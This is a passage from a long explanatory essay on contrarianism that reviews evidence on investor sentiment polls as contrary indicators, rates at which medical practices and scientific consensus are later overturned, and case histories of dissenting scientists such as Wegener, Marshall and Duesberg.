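Returns tended to be lower after more bullish polls, as contrarians expect, but the effect is small. Over this period the index gained a little over 4% in an average half-year, and half-year returns typically differed from that average by about 11 points. If the poll is one standard deviation more bullish than usual, the expected gain falls by about 0.11 × 11, or 1.2 points, to roughly 3%. An investor who sold stocks on that signal would usually have missed a gain, so the poll would have justified expecting slightly lower returns but not betting on a fall.

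Users of the poll often reply that only extreme readings count. LPL Research, in *Investor Sentiment Hits Extremely Bearish Levels*, looked at the 4% of weeks since 1987 in which net bullishness was more than two standard deviations below average. After those weeks, the S&P 500 beat its usual return by 0.3 percentage points over three months, 0.7 over six months and 0.6 over a year.

The most famous success of investor surveys as a contrary indicator came on 5 March 2009, when a record 70.3% of respondents to the AAII survey expected stocks to fall, days before the market turned up. But the share of optimists had been about as low in January 2008, as Validea's *AAII Sentiment Survey* points out, and the S&P 500 fell 34% over the next year.

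The newsletter count has a similar record. Solt and Statman (1988), in *How Useful is the Sentiment Index?*, found that as a contrary indicator it was right exactly as often as it was wrong from 1963 to 1985. Clarke and Statman (1998), in *Bullish or Bearish?*, found that newsletter writers turned bullish after four good weeks, but that their mood didn't forecast returns. Greenwood and Shleifer's longer data do show a negative link between the count and returns over the next year, but it accounts for less than 4% of the variation in those returns. Still, in April 2000 the Los Angeles Times, in *Market Optimism Falls, But It’s Usually Worse at Bottoms*, called the count a "great" contrary indicator of the previous two decades. Solt and Statman attribute such loyalty to people's tendency to see patterns in random data and overlook the cases that don't fit.

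### Why a published signal fades

When LeCompte split the AAII data in two, the correlation was −0.22 in the first half and −0.01 in the second. Hengelbrock, Theissen and Westheide had already noticed the decline in *Market Response to Investor Sentiment* (2009). They estimated how the S&P 500's return over the next 26 weeks changed when net bullishness was ten points higher, controlling for interest rates and other variables that help to predict returns.

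| Period | Change in the next 26 weeks' return | Chance of so strong a link if there were none |
|---|---|---|
| July 1987 – June 1994 | −1.4 points | 1% |
| July 1994 – January 2001 | −0.9 points | 12% |
| February 2001 – June 2008 | −0.1 points | 84% |

One explanation is that traders learned the rule. Suppose everyone knows that a very bullish poll means the market will do 2% worse than usual over the next six months. Traders will sell as soon as the poll comes out. If enough of them do, prices drop 2% that morning, and anyone who sells in the afternoon gains nothing.

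Hengelbrock and colleagues looked for such selling. From 1987 to 1994, the S&P 500 did about 0.05% worse on publication days for every ten points the poll was more bullish. That fits the explanation, but the effect is small, and both it and the signal had disappeared in the later periods. They could only speculate about why the signal faded, but they note that the association moved its voting from post to the internet in 2000, which may have changed who answers.

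The original pattern may also have been partly luck. A 2016 study by the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff helps to separate luck from the effect of investors learning about a pattern, although it covers signals for choosing shares rather than for timing the market. Strategies based on 97 variables that academic papers had linked to returns earned 26% less after the period the original researchers had studied, and 58% less after publication. The 26% drop is a rough upper limit on how much of the original profit came from searching old data and finding chance patterns. Trading by investors who had read the papers probably caused much of the further drop.

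A German survey shows a further risk for contrarians. Sentix polls about 800 investors a week, three quarters of them private individuals, on the prospects of the DAX index of large German companies. From 2001 to 2008, ten extra points of net bullishness went with a DAX return 1.9 percentage points higher over the next eight weeks. After 26 weeks the gain had disappeared. Someone who applied the American contrarian rule in Germany would have sold before rises and bought before falls. In the same years, bullishness in the American AAII poll also tended to be followed by higher returns over one and four weeks, so the results seem to have depended more on the period than on the country.

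### How the tests flatter the signal

Half-year returns that start one week apart share 25 of their 26 weeks. The AAII data from 1987 to 2025 contain nearly 2,000 weekly readings but only 76 separate half-years, and ordinary statistical formulas treat each reading as new evidence. For 13-week returns between 1987 and 2008, Hengelbrock and colleagues found that the ordinary formula gave less than one chance in a thousand that luck alone would produce a link as strong as the poll's, while a simulation that allowed for the overlap gave about one in four.

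Analysts also have to decide what counts as extreme, and they can do so after seeing the results. Rotblut tested readings one standard deviation from the average, while LPL Research used two. Schaeffer's Investment Research averaged four weeks of readings and reported the best returns when net bullishness was below −10 (*AAII Bearish Tilt Could Be a Reliable Contrarian Indicator*, 2025). Each choice is reasonable, but someone who tries twenty unrelated rules with no predictive power has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes the usual 5% test for statistical significance.

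A different definition can reverse the result. *AA aye aye* (Goepfert, 2021) lists the weeks since 1987 when AAII members were gloomy although the S&P 500 was within 2% of its high for the year. Over the next month, the members tended to be right. Goepfert's business sells data on investor mood, yet he warns readers against treating everything as a contrary indicator, because "most things are not".

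### Fourteen indexes compared

Kazemi (2025), in *Sentiment-Induced Misvaluation and Predictability in Financial Markets*, argues that a good measure of mistaken optimism should rise and fall with prices as well as predict returns, since optimism is supposed to push prices up. High readings should come before low returns, and this link should strengthen over longer periods. Both patterns should hold for pessimism as well as optimism. He scored 14 indexes from −1 (worst) to 1 (perfect) on how many of these relationships they showed.

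None of the commonly used indexes met all the conditions. Surveys tended to move with the market but had little or no power to predict it. The AAII poll had a middling score of 0.45 and showed no meaningful forecasting power over periods shorter than a year. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler built the best-known academic index from market data such as the number of new share listings. It peaked too late, in March 2001, seven months after Kazemi's date for the top of the market.

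Three indexes that Kazemi built were among the best performers. The strongest, based on the tone of social media posts, scored 0.84 and accounted for 34% of the variation in 12-month returns between 1998 and 2022. When he forecast returns using only earlier data, that share fell to 11%. That would still be far better than the polls, but he designed the indexes partly to meet one of his own conditions, and the period includes only two or three major market falls. If traders come to rely on the index, it may lose its predictive power, as the AAII poll did.

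### Strategists, magazine covers and Jim Cramer

Fisher and Statman (2000), in *Investor Sentiment and Stock Returns*, found that returns tended to be lower after strategists, individual investors or newsletter writers were more optimistic, though the link was statistically significant only for strategists and individuals. Their data end in 1998, before the AAII signal had faded completely. They also found that the strategists' mood was unrelated to that of the other two groups, so contrarians who follow different gauges can get opposite signals.

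In the summer of 2026, two measures of investor mood gave opposite signals. According to the broker Charles Schwab, more AAII members expected a fall than a rise at the end of July, which under the contrary rule was a weak signal to buy. *Bank of America avisa* (García Villarejo, 2026) reports that a week later the bank's "bull-bear" indicator, which is separate from its average of strategists' recommendations, was at its highest since 2021, and that the bank advised clients to cut risk. The bank's survey of fund managers had given a similar warning in February, when *Why fund managers are ‘uber-bullish’ despite AI concerns* (Baxter, 2026) reported the most optimistic answers since June 2021. An investor who sold on that warning would have been out of the market for almost six months before the bull-bear reading.

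An older rule holds that small investors are usually wrong. Neal and Wheatley (1998) tested three measures of small investors' mood on data from 1933 to 1993. They found little evidence that the odd-lot ratio, which compares sales and purchases in trades of fewer than 100 shares, predicted returns. The other two measures, based on investment funds, did predict whether small companies' stocks would outperform those of large companies.

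Magazine covers became a popular contrary indicator largely because of one example. In August 1979 *Business Week* ran the cover line "The Death of Equities." A long boom in share prices followed, but it began only in August 1982, when the S&P 500 was slightly lower than when the magazine appeared.

Tom Arnold, John Earl and David North tested magazine coverage as a contrary indicator in 2007, using 20 years of headlines about companies in *Business Week*, *Fortune* and *Forbes*. Flattering stories generally marked the end of a company's unusually good performance, and critical stories the end of unusually bad performance. One would expect this if editors choose companies because they have just done remarkably well or badly, since such runs seldom last. Returns after a flattering story should therefore be ordinary, which is no reason to bet against the company.

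In March 2023 the US firm Tuttle Capital Management started a fund that bet against shares praised by the television host Jim Cramer and bought ones he disliked. By January 2024, when Tuttle announced that it would close the fund, the fund had lost about 15%, while the S&P 500 had gained more than a fifth. Less than a year of results is weak evidence of Cramer's skill. But a host who recommends many shares is mostly betting that the market will rise, which it usually does, so a fund that does the opposite starts at a disadvantage.

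A scoreboard on LeCompte's website, shown beside his *Survey of Research on Investor Sentiment Metrics*, covers far more forecasts. It lists 1,206 predictions that 42 market commentators had made since 2022, of which 41% had proved right by 20 November 2026. Reversing every prediction would have been right about 59% of the time, but always predicting a rise would have been right 62% of the time. Only one of the commentators, Ed Yardeni, did better than that. The 41% score doesn't prove that the commentators' predictions were evidence for the opposite outcome, because someone who knew nothing and randomly predicted a fall seven times out of eight would have scored about the same.

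## How often does scientific consensus turn out to be wrong?

Economic forecasts can be checked within a year or two, but scientists can agree on something for decades before anyone learns whether they were right. Lists of famous errors can't give a failure rate, but medicine has better records. Several teams have each taken a defined set of medical claims and counted how many later failed, finding failure rates between 9% and 40%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how the teams chose their claims.

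### Counting failures in medicine

In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) collected 474 conclusions from studies of cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999. A panel of experts rated each conclusion as true, true but obsolete, or false, as Clough explains in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*. In 2000, 60% were rated still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. They estimated the half-life of a conclusion at 45 years.

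Conclusions from well-designed studies lasted no longer than the rest. In randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, whether the result was positive mattered more. An estimated 68% of negative conclusions survived for 50 years, against 14% of positive ones. Few trials were that old in 2000, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is wide. The panel also could not catch errors that experts still shared in 2000.

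Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, examined 49 studies of treatments, published in leading journals from 1990 to 2003, that other papers had cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that the treatment worked. Later studies that were larger or better designed contradicted 7 of the 45 (16%), found much smaller or more limited benefits in another 7, and confirmed 20. Nobody had properly retested the remaining 11. Five of the six studies without random assignment were contradicted or had overstated the benefit, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. Many citations do not show that experts agree with a study, though, and Ioannidis notes that some citations are critical.

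Treatments already in use better reflect what doctors agree on. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, went through ten years of one leading journal and counted "reversals", meaning trials that found an existing practice no better than a lesser one. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, widened the search and excluded 19 cases in which reviews of the wider evidence disagreed with the trial. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* does the same for cancer journals. *Evidence reversals in primary care research* instead examines whether a doctors' reference work still agreed in 2019 with trials published in the early 2000s.

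| | Sample | Tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | One journal, 2001–2010 | 363 studies of established practices | 146 (40%) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 trials of established practices | 396 (24%) |
| *The frequency of medical reversals* | Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 trials of established practices | 64 (13%) |
| *Evidence reversals in primary care research* | Trials chosen for quality and relevance to family doctors | 408 trial results | 35 (9%) |

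The definition of "established" can be loose here. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted any practice that appeared in guidelines or that doctors or patients used outside trials, so their list includes fitness trackers for weight loss. In 17 of the 35 reversals in the primary care sample, a treatment that had looked no better than the alternative later proved superior.

Guidelines written by medical societies are the closest thing medicine has to an official consensus, and they change slowly. Mark Neuman and colleagues followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines (American College of Cardiology, *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time*, 2014). The next editions kept 80% of them, downgraded or reversed 9%, and left out 11%. The odds of losing a recommendation were about three times as high when it was based on expert opinion as when it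 was based on several randomised trials (Shore and Bradley, *Opinion based guideline recommendations less likely to stand the test of time*, 2014). Gholami, Khan and colleagues found only 11 reversals in 129 guidelines on digestive diseases, each of which contains many recommendations (*Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 2021).

### Which treatments get tested

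None of these figures is the chance that a given medical consensus is false. Steven Novella, a neurologist who edits the website Science-Based Medicine, points out that if researchers test a treatment that doctors already use, somebody probably doubted it. He adds that leading journals may prefer to publish reversals.

A made-up example shows how much this can distort a rate. Suppose doctors use 1,000 treatments. 900 are well founded, and 5% of those are useless. The other 100 are doubtful, and half of those are useless. So 95 of the 1,000, or just under 10%, don't work. Researchers test 80 of the doubtful treatments and 40 of the others, and 42 of the 120 fail, so the published failure rate is 35%.

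Prasad and colleagues found that, in the same ten years, 756 of 981 studies of new treatments (77%) favored the new treatment over the standard one, whereas only 38% of the studies of established practices supported the practice. This gap is better explained by how treatments come to be tested than by the idea that doctors' endorsement makes a treatment less likely to work. A new treatment usually reaches a large trial after doing well in smaller ones, while an established one usually reaches it after somebody has questioned it.

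Counts of reversals can also miss bad advice that was never tested or has not yet been withdrawn. In *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, Gholami and colleagues reviewed 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024 and found that 46% of the recommendations rested on expert opinion and only 14% on the best class of evidence. They suspect that reversals are rare in their field partly because nobody runs the trials that could cause them, and that medical societies are slow to accept results that contradict their advice. Doctors can also be slow to change. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, describe a 2007 trial which found that routinely inserting stents (tubes that hold an artery open) was no better than starting with drugs for patients with stable chest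 pain. Use of the procedure fell by 13% in the following month, but by 2010 it was back to its earlier level.

The failure rate among untested treatments could be higher or lower than the published rates. It is surely very low for treatments such as insulin for type 1 diabetes, which no one would compare with a placebo because patients die without it. It may be high for customs that doctors adopted long ago. Asked why so many established practices fail, Ioannidis told Ipaktchian (2012) that many had entered medicine with little or no evidence. Agreement on such a custom has much weaker support than agreement that smoking causes lung cancer, which rests on population studies, animal experiments and knowledge of how smoke damages DNA.

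Published reversal rates are the right reference class for betting on a trial of an established treatment that a major journal is about to publish, because that treatment has been through the same selection as the ones behind those rates. On the figures from Herrera-Perez and colleagues, a ticket that pays $1 if the trial is a reversal is worth about 24 cents. A contrarian could reasonably buy it for 10 cents, though she would still expect to lose about three times out of four.

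### What the opposite would have been

Of the 34 influential claims that Ioannidis could check against later research, 20 held up. In 7 cases the treatment worked less well than the first study had suggested. One trial found that immediately reopening a blocked artery with a balloon cut deaths and repeat heart attacks by 58% compared with a clot-dissolving drug, but later trials put the figure at about 30%. Someone who had expected a smaller benefit than the first trial reported would have been closer to the truth than someone who fully accepted or rejected its result. A treatment thought to work may also turn out to do nothing or to do harm. In 5 cases the treatment did nothing useful. Vitamin E had seemed to prevent heart disease in three studies, but in a larger trial the rate of heart attacks was almost the same with it as without it.

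Believing the opposite would have been correct in only 2 of the 34 cases, both of which concerned hormone therapy after the menopause. A study of nurses had found 44% less heart disease among women who took hormones, but a large randomised trial later found 29% more among women assigned to take them.

In four of the 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail, patients did worse with the treatment on something it was meant to improve. In one, people with fitness trackers lost 3.5 kg over two years, while those without them lost 5.9 kg. In most of the other 16, such as hip protectors for the elderly or nicotine patches in pregnancy, the main result was about the same with or without the treatment. Patients who refused these treatments would have done about as well and saved some trouble. But it would also have been wrong to conclude that nicotine patches make pregnant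 women smoke more.

A medical consensus is sometimes right when it forms but becomes outdated later. *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction* traces the history of the advice to give every heart-attack patient beta-blockers, which slow the heart. Trials had clearly shown that the drugs saved lives, so anyone who bet against the advice then would have been wrong. But those trials took place before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries and prescribed strong cholesterol drugs. Recent guidelines suggest that patients whose hearts still pump normally may not need beta-blockers indefinitely.

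### Laudan's list

Medical trials cover a few decades, but the philosopher Larry Laudan used older examples to argue against trusting successful science in his 1981 paper *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. Many philosophers had argued that a theory that keeps making accurate predictions must be at least roughly true, since otherwise its success would be a miracle. Laudan replied with a list of once-successful theories that scientists now reject. It included the theories of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off; caloric, a fluid that heat supposedly consisted of; and the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves through space. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose central objects we still believe in, there were half a dozen whose objects don't exist.

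The ether theory had experimental support. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel's wave theory, which he based on the ether, led to the prediction that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a round object's shadow. The prediction sounded absurd, but an experiment found the spot.

Many philosophers argue that the parts of a theory responsible for its success tend to survive when the theory is replaced. Physicists still use Fresnel's formulas for how much light glass reflects, although they have dropped the ether, the medium he thought carried light. Someone who bet against physicists' whole theory of light in 1880 would have been right that there is no ether but wrong about nearly everything one could measure.

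Peter Lewis, another philosopher, argued in 2001 that Laudan's conclusion doesn't follow even if his list is sound, for the same reason that expert endorsements can be informative when most of them are mistaken. Suppose that, as Laudan guessed, six successful theories are false for every one that is true, and that only one in a hundred of all proposed theories is true. Success then raises the odds that a theory is true from 1:99 to 1:6, a likelihood ratio of 16.5. It would be right to have some doubt about a successful theory, but much more confidence in it than in an untried rival.

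The examples on the list are also old. Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out in 2011 that at least 80% of all scientific work dates from after 1950, and he argued that the most successful theories have hardly changed since. If so, most of the relevant evidence comes from a period with few overthrows. A sceptic can reply that 60 or 70 years is a short time, and that people living just before an overthrow would also have seen a long stable period.

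### Vickers's criterion

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that outsiders can identify claims that will never be overturned without judging the evidence themselves. A claim qualifies if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a fact and their community is large, international and diverse. Vickers says no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. Laudan's examples mostly come from small, fairly uniform groups of European scholars. Vickers is especially cautious about fundamental physics, because very different theories there can fit the same observations. He also denies that geologists worldwide were ever close to unanimous in their long rejection of Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents.

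The record would be stronger evidence if someone had counted the claims. If 300 unrelated claims had met the standard and none had been overturned, the true failure rate would very probably be below 1%. But hardly anyone polled scientists before this century, so historians have to guess which claims would have met the standard, and they can easily decide in hindsight that a consensus that collapsed was never solid. Whether a claim meets the 95% threshold can also depend on the survey's wording. In Vickers's own survey, agreement that a virus causes COVID-19 fell just short of 95% under the stricter wording, although that claim is about as safe as any.

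The number of chromosomes, the packages of DNA, in a human cell is a hard case for the rule. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported 48. Other researchers confirmed his count, and textbooks gave it as fact for three decades. In 1955 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Sweden with better ways of spreading chromosomes apart on a slide, counted the correct number, 46. They mentioned that colleagues studying human liver cells had suspended their work because they kept finding only 46 and thought they were missing two.

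No one polled biologists in 1950, but at least 95% of them would very likely have called it a fact that humans have 48 chromosomes, and they were a large, international group. Vickers could reasonably reply that the relevant community was the handful of people who had counted human chromosomes themselves, mostly by similar methods, but that changes the rule. An outsider in 1950 would then have needed to know how many researchers had checked the number and whether they had used different methods, and a poll of biologists would not have revealed either.

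The case is also weak support for contrarianism. Someone who rejected the count of 48 human chromosomes because everyone believed it would have been right, but would have had no way of knowing whether the answer was 46, 47 or 50.

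## How often have scientists who defied their field been right?

People who distrust a scientific consensus often cite lists of geniuses whose colleagues laughed at them. In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on one widely shared list, which runs roughly in alphabetical order. By his count, about three of the ten fit that description.

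Two scientists on the list clearly fit the pattern of being rejected by their field and later vindicated. Other physicists ignored Hannes Alfvén for thirty years before his ideas proved mostly correct, and geologists long rejected J Harlen Bretz's claim that gigantic floods had carved part of Washington state. Alexander gave two more names half a point each. The rest had an easier time than the list suggests. The chemist Svante Arrhenius barely passed his doctorate, but Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the world's top chemists, travelled to Sweden to recruit him, and Arrhenius won a Nobel Prize about twenty years later. Robert Bakker, who argued that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, had learned the idea from his professor at Yale. The list's compiler admitted that nobody had ridiculed Francis Crick and James Watson.

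Alexander estimated that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. But his sample had only ten names, and he relied mostly on short biographies. He also worried that his defence of science could excuse anything, because a field's defenders can say that it corrected its past errors and that when some specialists attack its current view, that is how science works.

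Some people who think they are defying a field actually agree with it. Scott Alexander once believed that scientists were ignoring how much published research is unreliable, until he saw a poll in *Nature* in which 90% of the scientists surveyed called the problem a crisis. His *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) distinguishes the specialists who study a question from researchers in the wider field. Someone who sides with the specialists against the wider field is a dissenter only in a weak sense.

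### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. His best evidence came from ancient climates. About 280 million years ago, glaciers left traces in places that are now scattered over almost half the Earth, including its hottest deserts. With the southern continents back together, the traces cluster around the South Pole. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, this explanation impressed even his critics.

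Other parts of Wegener's case were poor. According to History of Geology, he used unreliable surveys to claim that land was moving by several metres a year, which critics soon refuted. Europe and North America are separating by about 2.5 centimetres a year. He suggested the Earth's rotation and the pull of the Sun and Moon moved the continents, but these forces are orders of magnitude too weak. According to Scientus' *Wegener Continental Drift*, he knew he had no workable mechanism but thought the evidence justified further discussion.

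Some of the opposition to Wegener was unfair. *100 Years of Drift* (The Mountain Mystery, 2016) reports that the American fossil-plant expert Ralph Chaney called Wegener's work on ancient climates amateurish, apparently unaware that Wegener had co-written the main textbook on the subject. But the physicist James Trefil writes that Germans debated Wegener's 1915 book widely, and that theoretical geophysicists tended to support it while geologists opposed it.

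Historians disagree about why opposition to continental drift lasted so long. Pellegrini (2019) quotes some who think that geologists had no rigorous way to test the idea and no convincing mechanism for it. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, rejects the explanation that geology was not ready for a new theory, since geologists were already unhappy with their theories of how mountains form. She also doubts that the missing mechanism was decisive, because geologists had accepted ice ages long before anyone could explain them. By about 1930, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had also proposed that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could carry continents, which is much closer to the modern explanation. Frankel (2012), in *The continental drift controversy*, dates the dispute over mechanism to 1921–1951.

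A fair-minded outsider in the 1920s could have treated continental drift as a serious possibility, but had little reason to think it more likely than not. Better evidence came in the 1950s, when the magnetism of old rocks suggested that continents had moved relative to one another. In the 1960s, surveys found matching magnetic stripes on either side of mid-ocean ridges, as expected if new sea floor forms at a ridge and spreads outwards. Most geologists accepted drift within a few years. An outsider who followed the evidence closely might have accepted it a decade before they did, but still more than forty years after Wegener proposed it.

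Even then, Wegener was only partly right. He thought that continents plough through the ocean crust like icebergs through water, but both ride on moving plates. In 1968 Chester Longwell of Yale, who had opposed drift since the 1920s, conceded that its supporters might have been right, but mostly for "the wrong reasons". That was a fair criticism of Wegener's mechanism, but not of his evidence from glaciers.

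### The bacterium in the stomach

In the early 1980s most doctors believed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, which are sores in the stomach or just below it. They also believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) describes how two Australian doctors changed their colleagues' minds.

In 1979 the pathologist Robin Warren noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample, and over the next two years he found them in many more. Barry Marshall, a trainee, joined him in 1981. In 1982 they examined 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had ulcers just below the stomach. An Australian conference that accepted 59 of 67 submissions rejected Marshall's report, but *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published the study in 1984.

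The critics had data too. Acid-reducing drugs healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, as the doctor Kimball Atwood points out on Science-Based Medicine. A large American study had found no bacteria in 1,180 stomach samples, according to *Helicobacter pylori Infection*, a review of research on the bacterium. Pathologists had seen bacteria in stomachs since the 1870s, but had usually dismissed them as contamination. Even if the bacteria did live in the stomach, they might have been a result of ulcers or unrelated to them, since most infected people never get an ulcer.

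The weak point of the acid theory was that ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking acid-reducing drugs. Marshall and Warren had also seen the bacteria in so many samples themselves that they could rule out contamination more easily than outsiders could. They therefore had more reason to be confident than someone who had only heard about their work.

In July 1984 Marshall drank a broth full of the bacteria, as the Lasker Foundation recounts. He developed an inflamed stomach but no ulcer. That showed that the bacterium could cause inflammation, which was not the main point in dispute. The decisive evidence came from treating patients:

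| Published | Comparison | Ulcers that came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Infection persisted | 84% within a year |
| | Infection gone | 21% within a year |
| 1993 | Acid-reducing drug alone | 85% |
| | Acid-reducing drug plus antibiotics | 2% |

The first trial left room for doubt because some patients took bismuth, which might have protected the stomach lining without killing bacteria. Bismuth also darkens the stools, so patients could guess which treatment they were getting. Walter Peterson, a gastroenterologist, raised the bismuth objection in print in 1991. The 1993 trial, by an Austrian team, answered the objection by using no bismuth. In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

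An outsider who read the journals could have judged the theory likely by 1988 and nearly certain by 1993. Several early opponents changed their minds just as fast. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease expert, thought a 1983 talk by Marshall was "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard", but later became a leading researcher on the bacterium.

The bacterial theory of ulcers was vindicated, but it now has dissenters too. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, a paper from May 2026, argues that the evidence shows only an association between the bacterium and ulcers. But in trials, ulcers mostly stopped coming back once antibiotics had removed the infection, which is evidence of more than an association. At most, the dissenters could still argue that the bacterium keeps ulcers from healing but does not start them.

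### Dissenters who looked just as good

Marshall was not the first doctor to treat ulcers with antibiotics. Atwood tells the story of John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner who decided in 1958 that an infection caused ulcers. His pill combined three antibiotics with vitamin A, and he eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. A leading American journal rejected his paper. In 1967 he asked the Greek government to compare his pill in 50 patients with the usual treatment in another 50, and it refused. The next year the Athens Medical Association fined him. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren's work.

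Lykoudis was probably right, but at the time he looked like a quack. He offered testimonials instead of records of how each patient fared, and he could not identify the bacterium. Atwood compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with enzymes and coffee enemas. Gonzalez also had grateful patients and political allies, and he too asked for a fair test. In the resulting study, published in 2010, patients with pancreatic cancer who chose his regimen lived for a median of about four months, compared with about fourteen for those who chose chemotherapy.

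Infection theories have also done great harm. In the early twentieth century some psychiatrists decided that bacteria in the mouth caused insanity. They pulled out patients' teeth and tonsils and, when patients did not improve, removed stomachs, ovaries and colons.

Great ability doesn't protect a dissenter from error. Linus Pauling, who had won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, argued from 1970 that large doses of vitamin C would prevent many colds. People who take it daily catch about as many colds as anyone else, though adults' colds end about 8% sooner. In 1976 Pauling and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying cancer patients given vitamin C had lived more than four times as long as similar patients in old hospital records. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic then randomly assigned patients to vitamin C or a placebo and found no benefit. Pauling objected that most of them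 had already had chemotherapy, which might have weakened their immune systems. A second trial, in 1985, left out such patients and still found no benefit. Some researchers are still testing vitamin C given by drip against cancer.

Peter Duesberg, a virologist at Berkeley, helped find the first known cancer gene in a virus. In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and could not cause AIDS, and he later blamed drug use. He objected, among other things, that researchers had not met the traditional conditions for proving that a microbe causes a disease, which include producing the disease by infecting a healthy animal. A sceptic made the same objection to the ulcer theory in 1995. But contaminated blood products had given HIV to some British men with severe haemophilia and not others. By the early 1990s, the infected men were dying at about ten times the rate of the uninfected. New drugs that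 attack HIV then cut AIDS deaths in the United States by nearly half between 1996 and 1997.

Duesberg's dissent affected policy in South Africa. President Thabo Mbeki put him on an advisory panel in 2000, and Mbeki's government was slow to provide HIV drugs. Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

Someone who bet on the dissenters with the most impressive careers would have wrongly chosen Pauling and Duesberg over Marshall, who was a trainee, and Wegener, who was not a geologist.

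### The missing denominator

Nobody keeps a list of scientists who defied their field and were wrong. People remember Pauling and Duesberg partly because both were already eminent. Most failed dissenters leave behind a few uncited papers, or manuscripts that no journal accepted.

Suppose a list names 40 vindicated dissenters. If half of all dissenters turn out to be right, there were 80 dissenters. If one in a hundred is right, there were 4,000, and if one in a thousand is right, there were 40,000. The list is the same in all three cases, so it can't show whether a new dissenter has a 50% chance of being right or a 0.1% chance. A longer list wouldn't help without a count of all dissenters.

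Ridicule is only weak evidence that a dissenting scientist is right. Suppose 1,000 scientists defy their field and 20 of them are right. Colleagues ridicule 15 of those 20 (75%) and 686 of the 980 who are wrong (70%). Then 15 of the 701 ridiculed scientists are right, or 2.1%, compared with 2% of all the dissenters. Ridicule would be stronger evidence only if colleagues mocked correct ideas much more often than incorrect ones.

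The rate at which medical trials overturn accepted treatments measures how often a field was wrong. We can't infer from it how often the field's critics were right, because most of them may be wrong even when the field is wrong too.

Atwood's recollections allow a rough count of failures as well as successes for one narrow type of claim, that a particular disease is an infection. He recalls that as a medical student in the 1970s he would have bet that sarcoidosis, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis were all infections. More than thirty years later, researchers had not found an infectious cause for any of them. In that time they did find bacteria or viruses behind ulcers, Lyme disease, Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS. Someone who remembered only those five would think that infection theories are nearly always right.

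### Does unusual research pay?

It is easier to measure whether unconventional research brings career rewards than whether it is right. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) analysed 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical papers and recorded which chemicals appeared together in each one. It classed papers as new if they linked a pair of chemicals for the first time, as "jumps" if they introduced a previously unstudied chemical, and as repeats if they only repeated known links. Between 1983 and 2002, repeat papers received 8.38 citations on average, new ones 11.00 and jumps 12.90.

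These averages leave out projects that never led to a paper. Foster and colleagues therefore calculated how often risky projects could fail before they stopped being worthwhile. A scientist who cares only about citations should be indifferent between a jump and a repeat if

12.90 × chance that a jump succeeds = 8.38 × chance that a repeat succeeds

so a jump has to be at least 65% as likely as a repeat to end in a published paper. For new work the figure is 76%. Foster and colleagues think that the true chances are lower, and that safe projects therefore usually pay better. If a jump were only half as likely to succeed as a repeat, for example, it would earn about 6.5 citations for every 8.4 that the repeat earned.

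Scientists still take more risks than this calculation justifies. Foster and colleagues' best explanation is that they do so in the hope of fame. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links more often than typical scientists did. But the denominator is missing again, so a high share of risk-takers among prizewinners doesn't show that risk-takers have a good chance of winning a prize. Studying a new chemical also usually doesn't contradict anyone, so the rewards for openly defying a field could be better or worse than these figures suggest.

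*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the small research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar areas whose leaders were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the area, while scientists who had never worked with the deceased published 8.6% more. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no earlier work in the area, and it was largest among highly cited papers. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

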